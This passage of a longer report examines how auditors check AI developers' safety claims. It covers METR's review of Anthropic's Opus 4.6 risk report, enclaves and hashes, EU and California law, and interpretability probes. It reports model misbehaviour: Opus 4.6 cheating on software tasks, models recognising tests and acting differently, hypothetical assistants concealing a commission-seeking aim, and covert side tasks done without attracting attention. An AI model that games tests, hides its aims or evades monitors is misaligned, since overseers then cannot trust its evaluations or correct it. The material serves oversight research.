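METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR had some results from testing the model for other purposes, but its review consisted of reading and asking questions, and it did not repeat Anthropic's experiments.

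METR mainly doubted whether the tests were sensitive enough, since Opus 4.6 might have recognised them as artificial. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on software tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although METR had not checked the two models the same way. Anthropic's assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, so METR suspected it could have missed more.

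METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

METR learned of problems in one experiment only because Anthropic disclosed them privately. The experiment measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real score was probably lower than the published one. The disclosure made METR slightly less concerned about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. An auditor who had rerun the experiment might have found the problems without being told.

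A staff survey shows how a reviewer can repeat a developer's mistake. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially given other answers, but Anthropic then contacted them. In the sabotage review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. METR corrected this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), after Anthropic revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so only 15 of the 16 had given the reported answer.

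METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It also objected that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which someone could choose while believing the chance was 40%. METR still agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this judgment largely on its own evaluations and months of public use. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

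METR's access has varied since then. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The next month, METR had extensive access to non-public data when it reviewed another part of the same report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

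### Confidentiality and independence

Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 sabotage review. It did not do so, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor point about how training had changed. A veto is still a problem because readers of the published reviews cannot tell whether a company has blocked a critical one. METR said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. Anthropic again had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but made no redactions.

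Redactions can also leave readers with little to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers progress faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's account of it.

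Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. They suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and that only some members of the team see the most sensitive material. The developer's board could receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. To protect the travel company's customers, the auditor's program could similarly check the payment log on the company's own servers and export only the violations, without names or destinations.

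Auditors also need to keep their test bookings secret, because if the company sees them in advance, it can train the assistant to handle those bookings well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests.

It is harder to keep an auditor independent when the company chooses and pays it, because an auditor who is too critical may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditing firms. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

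The people who promote auditing have interests too. Brundage founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote independent audits, and according to The Decoder its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, and three work at METR. Brundage has replied that the employees who donated know about the problems inside the companies and want more accountability. That may well be true, but such ties still need to be disclosed.

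Auditors can get better terms as they gain experience. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

### Tying a result to the model in use

An accurate audit is of little use to customers if the company then serves a different model. The auditor can identify the audited model by its hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from the weights file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The auditor can also hash the test set and formula B, and include all the hashes in a signed evidence record.

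A new system prompt or a new source of refund terms could change how the assistant describes tickets without changing the hash of its weights. The record therefore needs hashes of the prompt and the source as well. Brundage and colleagues warn that small changes to prompts, filters or tools can make an audit of the same model misleading.

Hashes can also protect the payment log. In a tamper-evident audit trail, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes a charge from March, the next entry no longer matches. The company could recalculate every later hash to hide the deletion, so it should send the latest hash to the auditor each day. The auditor can then detect any change to older entries, but cannot tell from the trail whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. The gateway should also log the hash of the specification version behind each decision, so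 that the auditor can detect edits to old versions.

None of this proves which model the company's servers are running. The company could publish the hash of the audited model but serve a cheaper one. At AAL-2, auditors would look for such a switch by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and served models. Special hardware can provide stronger evidence.

### Running a test inside secure hardware

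Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of encrypted memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software the enclave is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to let a company and an auditor run a test together without showing each other the model or the questions:

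1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The company and the auditor check the attestation before they send it anything.
2. The company uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and test set.
3. The enclave runs the test. It publishes the result in a public log, with a signed attestation that includes hashes of the model, the test code and the test set.
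4. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that its weights match the audited hash and stops if they do not. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the prompt and response to the model and its test result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their enclaves could not use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models, so they ran the model on slower general-purpose processors (CPUs). They also compressed the weights to fit in memory.

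| | Enclave on a CPU | CPU alone | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (words or word-parts) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the CPU alone and 48 times as much as the GPU. Suppose the travel company ran 3,000 test bookings of 2,000 tokens each on this model. One enclave would take about 38 days and cost about $350, while the GPU would take about eight hours and cost about $7. The enclave is affordable, but the company would probably have released another version before the enclave finished the test.

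Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. But in 2025 such enclaves could not span several GPUs, which ruled out models too large for one GPU. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, but only for small systems not in commercial use.

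Compression creates another gap. Schnabl and colleagues suggest testing a compressed version of a model and deploying the full one, because the enclave can attest that the compressed version came from the full model. But the attestation would not prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype, their accuracy on MMLU differed by 7.5 percentage points.

An attested score establishes that this test code, run on this model with this test set, produced this result, but not that the test measures the claim. If the judge misses every misleading message, the enclave will attest a perfect score for R3. The published hash of the test code does not reveal the mistake, so someone independent still has to read the code and a sample of the conversations.

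The guarantee also depends on the hardware. Intel (2025) acknowledged that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University had extended a physical attack on encrypted memory to its newer server chips. Intel considers such attacks outside the scope of its protection. They are especially worrying when the company under audit owns the computer, so the auditor should prefer a computer in somebody else's building. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the weights.

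With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, similar to a hash, to its weights and then proves mathematically that those weights produced a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But Schnabl and colleagues describe such methods as orders of magnitude slower. If the proofs made the 38-day test 100 times slower, it would take more than ten years on one machine. The technique is more practical for small networks or a few selected answers, and it too proves only that the computation was correct, not that the test was good.

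### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with the Act, though the evidence about a language model may not be enough to demonstrate it. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's design specifications, testing procedures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. It does not require formal specifications or trace links.

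These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation also allows small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, to provide simplified documentation. A travel-booking assistant is probably not high-risk, so its developer would not need to produce this documentation.

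The Act also lets providers of most systems listed in Annex III assess themselves, with biometric systems as the main exception, so a documented system has not necessarily had an outside audit. Fortune (2026) reported, contrary to the Act, that high-risk systems must undergo an external assessment before sale.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can order the companies it supervises to give access to their systems and explain how they work, and it can appoint independent auditors to help. But it does not have to appoint auditors, so companies do not face regular audits. The postponement did not affect the start of the Office's full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery.

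The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to report their risk assessments to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. Fortune notes that some people interpret the AI Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors. But an outsider who evaluates a model does not necessarily check the developer's other claims.

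California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this does not cover the travel company's promise about payments.

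In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier developers' models and for evaluators working inside the companies.

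## Properties the chain cannot reach

An auditor with full access to a company's records and models still could not check every safety claim, because of three obstacles that may need separate remedies. Nobody has written a formula that captures harm, honesty or good judgement, so a proof has to cover a simpler substitute. A model with a hidden aim might leave the same test record as a model without one. Proving a claim about the outside world requires a simplified description of that world, which can be wrong even if the proof is right.

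### Properties with no formal statement

The travel company could replace R3, the rule against misleading users, with a rule a program can check. For example, it could require the assistant to copy every sentence about refunds word for word from the airline's fare rules.

This would stop the assistant from inventing refund terms. But it could still mislead a traveller by copying "Tickets are refundable within 24 hours of booking" and leaving out the next sentence, which excludes flights that leave within a week. If the company required the assistant to copy the whole page, many travellers would not read it.

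Lawmakers have the same difficulty. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) discusses Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. The Act does not define how accurate an interpretation has to be. A developer could give them saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output. An auditor could confirm that the maps exist, but not that anyone who looked at them understood the system.

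Harm is another example. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests specifying a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. One way to write this is:

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number that somebody has to choose. The comparison is sensible because the assistant should not take the blame for a storm that would have stranded the traveller anyway. But people disagree about whether "harm" in the formula includes a €300 ticket the traveller later regrets. Ammann treats such choices as an open problem and wants research into how the people affected could deliberate over them.

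A substitute can still be good enough if it is stricter than the original property, because proving the substitute then proves the original too. Suppose the assistant could send only 50 fixed messages, and reviewers agreed that none of them could mislead anyone in any situation. A proof that it sends nothing else would support R3 very strongly, although the reviewers' agreement would remain a human judgement. Customers would also have a much less useful assistant. The company can therefore get closer to a guarantee by giving the model less freedom, but it bought a language model to handle questions that nobody had foreseen.

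Good judgement is harder to replace in this way. A good travel agent knows when to warn a customer that a connection is too tight and when the customer would rather take the risk. A rule such as "warn about every connection under 60 minutes" covers only a small part of that skill.

### What a passed test shows about a hidden aim

Suppose the company also claims that its assistant "has no aim except to help the traveller". During training, the model may have picked up a different aim, such as selling the hotels that pay the highest commission. It may also have learned to recommend hotels fairly whenever a conversation looks like a test.

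The company's 3,750 clean trials would not rule this out. The upper bound from random trials holds only if the assistant behaves the same way with customers as in the trials, and this model would not. More generally, Seth and Sankarapu note that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it.

How much a passed test should reassure an auditor depends on how often a concealing model would pass. Suppose the auditor starts with a 5% probability that the model conceals an aim. Models with nothing to hide always pass the test, and concealing models pass it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 conceal an aim and 45 of those pass, along with all 950 of the others. Of the 995 models that pass, 45 conceal an aim, which is about 4.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

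P(conceals | passes) = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.045

The test has barely changed the auditor's estimate. A test that concealing models usually fail is much more informative:

| Share of concealing models that pass | Probability of a concealed aim after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

Behavioural tests can support a claim that a model has no hidden objectives if models that conceal their aims sometimes fail them. If such models pass 10% of the time, one passed test would cut the probability of a hidden objective to about a tenth of what it was. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests cannot support the claim, however well evaluators carry them out, but this is strictly correct only in the first row, where the model conceals its aim perfectly.

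Nobody knows how often a model with a secret aim would pass an audit. Researchers can train a model to have such an aim and count how often auditors find it. But an aim planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so the rate measured this way might not apply to accidental aims. METR's main doubt about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 concerned the pass rate.

Running more tests helps only if the tests miss concealment for different reasons. If a concealing model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, it would pass all ten about 35% of the time, and ten passes would lower the auditor's estimate of the chance of concealment to 1.8%. But a model that recognises the first test as artificial will probably recognise the other nine. If it always passes all ten or none, the auditor learns no more from ten passes than from one.

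In this example, only concealing models fail the test, so a failure would show that the model is concealing. In practice, an assistant might recommend an expensive hotel because it misread the price. The auditor would have to find out why it failed before concluding anything about its aims.

### Laws and the "audit gap"

Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks to see whether outsiders could check the claims those documents rely on. Seventeen are national or international instruments from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, a United Nations resolution, a vetoed California bill, and AI developers' safety frameworks.

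Seth and Sankarapu used five levels of access. An evaluator at the lowest level can only send the model prompts and read its answers. The next levels add company documents, then some of the model's internal data, then its full weights and training data. The highest level is an inspection by a state with legal powers. For each instrument, they compared the access its evidence requires with the access outside evaluators routinely get, and called the difference the "audit gap".

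They rated an instrument green if evaluators could already check its claims, amber if special access arrangements could make checking possible, and red if checking would require access that evaluators do not have at scale. They rated sixteen instruments amber and three red. Only Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, received a partly green rating, and the United Nations resolution received no rating.

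They also say a safety claim has "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support what the developer concludes from it. Such a claim may still be true. The assistant might have no aim except to help the traveller, even though the company's clean trials would be fragile support for that claim.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for many claims, including limits on bias, robustness to specified changes in the input, and the presence of a capability. For example, the travel company could use tests to show that its assistant makes no more mistakes in French than in English. But Seth and Sankarapu reject such evidence for claims that deception or hidden objectives are absent.

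The ratings involve a lot of judgement. California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act have the same entry for access, testing plus documents, but SB 53 is rated red and Article 55 is rated amber. Seth and Sankarapu explain the red rating by reading into SB 53 an assumption that developers can show their models have no hidden objectives. The law requires a summary of the developer's risk assessment, which is a weaker demand. Seth and Sankarapu also rated the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy amber without listing an access level for it.

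They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their discussion mentions four red entries but their table has three, apparently because they counted the vetoed California bill twice. They acknowledge that the ratings are partly normative and invite others to repeat the work.

The survey's main finding held when its ratings were varied. Even if five disputed instruments were re-rated green for simple claims, outsiders still could not verify that a model has no hidden objectives. But this result follows almost automatically from the survey's argument that no outsider can currently verify such a thing, so applying the argument to 21 documents adds little independent support for it. The survey's most useful contribution is its advice to lawmakers to separate claims that tests can settle from claims that something inside a model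 is absent.

### Looking inside the model

A concealing model and an honest one that give the same answers may still differ internally. Researchers look for such differences in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from responses they know are honest or deceptive, then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones. They can then use the same weights to score new responses.

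Seth and Sankarapu cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at these rates, false alarms would outnumber real cases if deception were rare. Suppose 100 of the travel assistant's 100,000 messages were deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest messages, so only about 9% of the flagged messages would be deceptive. People could still review the roughly 1,100 flagged messages, so the probe would be useful for finding problems.

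A model can also have a hidden aim without giving a deceptive response. An assistant that wants to sell high-commission hotels can recommend one truthfully, and a probe for deception might not flag the response. An auditor therefore cannot use the 95% in the Bayes calculation as the chance of catching a model that conceals its aim.

The auditor also needs the model's weights and activations, and a set of examples that the developer did not use to build the probe. Outside evaluators do not routinely get these.

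*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary English. The method starts with two copies of the model under study and trains them together. One copy learns to describe a set of activations in writing, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training aims to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the information in them.

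Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Automated auditors with the method also did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and sometimes succeeded without seeing its training data.

That last result matters because earlier evidence was harder to interpret. Seth and Sankarapu cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. The teams differed in both tools and data, so the comparison does not show how much the tools contributed.

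The descriptions can still be wrong. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods, and an auditor should do the same.

Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe how it behaves. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers subtracted an activation pattern associated with recognising a test. The model's score for misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. The original score may therefore have depended partly on the model detecting the test, but the change may also have disrupted the model and caused some of the misaligned behaviour itself.

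Internal evidence can help a good deal if it is independent of the model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that an internal check catches 80% of concealing models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A model that passed both this check and the earlier test with the 90% pass rate would have about a 0.9% probability of concealing an aim, compared with 4.5% after the test alone. However, the company could estimate the 80% detection rate only from models whose hidden aims somebody already knew.

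A developer could also train a model until the probe stopped flagging it, without removing the aim. Seth and Sankarapu take this risk seriously and propose that developers supply three kinds of evidence together:

- A probe for the property that the developer claims.
- An experiment showing that the model's behaviour changes when researchers alter the relevant internal parts.
- A comparison showing that these parts appeared during safety training.

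An independent evaluator would repeat all three in a secure enclave and publish the result, even if unfavourable. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller versions of the second experiment feasible for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They think current enclaves cannot run full experiments on models with 405 billion parameters or more.

However, their pilot would not test the claim about the travel assistant's aims, because it accepts only claims that an evaluator can settle using a set of examples. One such claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. That claim is about behaviour, which the internal evidence would help to explain. A claim that a model has no hidden aims does not fit the format.

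The two best-known interpretability teams in industry no longer have a complete account of a model as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith) announced Google DeepMind's change of direction in December 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has also moved towards work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, although Seth and Sankarapu described Anthropic as an exception in May 2026.

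Seth and Sankarapu are harsh on Anthropic when they call the earlier changes a retreat, because Lindsey argues that internal evidence has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate activations into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

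### Proofs about the outside world

Formula B identifies the payee by an account number. If a fraudster has changed the airline's number in a payment directory, the traveller can approve the payment and the gateway can correctly find that it satisfies B, but the money goes to the fraudster. The proof about the gateway is still valid, but the description of the world wrongly lists that number as the airline's.

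Some researchers want proofs that cover much more of the world than this. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
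- **A safety specification**, which defines the effects that people will accept.
- **A verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

One application would be a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would describe what a DNA sequence could do after leaving the machine, and the specification would set a limit on the risk of harm. The machine would make a sequence only if there was a proof that the risk stayed below the limit.

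Proofs are attractive because they cover cases that nobody has tested, and a capable attacker or AI system will search for those cases. Supporters also point out that people would not have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, simple program can check the proof.

Critics argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can yet translate enough of the world into symbols. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the program, but not a broken transistor or an unexpected gust of wind.

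Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. A proof that a new virus was harmless would also have to cover years of its effects. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, a model of its effects would have to include the people who read its messages and whatever they did next.

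Supporters answer that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. Engineers can also choose narrower claims to prove. For example, they can prove that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens by reasoning about how it compares strings of letters, without simulating a human body.

This is a good answer for many systems, including the payment gateway. But the narrower claim brings back the problem of substitutes, because the DNA machine could satisfy its proof and still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

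Design also helps less when the harm occurs in somebody else's system. Engineers can prove that a program resists certain attacks because they know what the program is supposed to do. To prove that it will never damage another company's database, they would need an exact description of that database, including faults its owner has not found, because an ordinary request might trigger one.

Supporters also point out that physicists and engineers already have reliable mathematical models of bridges, circuits and fluids. Aircraft certification depends on such models. Seth and Sankarapu note, though, that aviation works partly because engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and because physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. They see no similar limits for frontier AI.

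Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose a proof establishes that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong in some relevant way is δ. In the worst case, harm is certain whenever the model is wrong, so:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the overall bound is about 1%. Reducing ε to one in a billion would make almost no difference, so the developer would do better to test the world model.

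A world model does not have to be exact, because engineers can prove a property for a range of possible worlds, such as every wind speed up to 100 kilometres per hour. A wider range makes δ smaller, because the real world is more likely to fall inside it, but it also makes the property harder to prove. Ammann's plan includes this kind of uncertainty, along with monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. A monitor could warn an operator that the wind had passed the limit, but it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to measure.

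### What has happened to the proposals since 2024

Supporters expected AI to become very good at proving theorems, and it has. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that cheap AI-written proofs would bring formal verification into ordinary software development. It hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible to formally verify software at a much larger scale. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge used Claude to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified in November 2026.

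The critics had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, so this does not settle the dispute. They doubted that it would soon help as much with world models and specifications. Ammann, who supports the approach, also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier. Easier proofs do not reduce δ or the disagreement about what "harm" means.

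The largest test of these ideas described in supporters' cited sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, with mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would check a proof before allowing an action.

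ARIA has changed the plan twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities without it.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and concentrated on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

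Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. This aim is much less ambitious about controlling AI itself, although the tools may now have more uses.

The programme's move to cybersecurity makes the world model less of a problem, because a program's code is available exactly, whereas nobody has an exact description of an energy grid and its customers. An earlier DARPA project also set a good precedent. Its engineers used formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by security testers.

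ARIA says it made the move because AI is progressing quickly and better security is urgently needed, and Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices. The move should therefore not be read as an admission that the critics were right, but it does mean that the programme will produce less evidence about the question that divided the two sides.

Ammann raises one of the critics' practical objections as an unsolved problem. Someone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. Hashes and enclaves can help with software, but to match a proof to a DNA machine, an inspector has to examine the machine.

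Some work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how the chains operate, and is now testing its methods with industrial partners. If the team's guarantees hold when a factory closes or a shipment spoils, that result would be more relevant to the dispute than another verified program.
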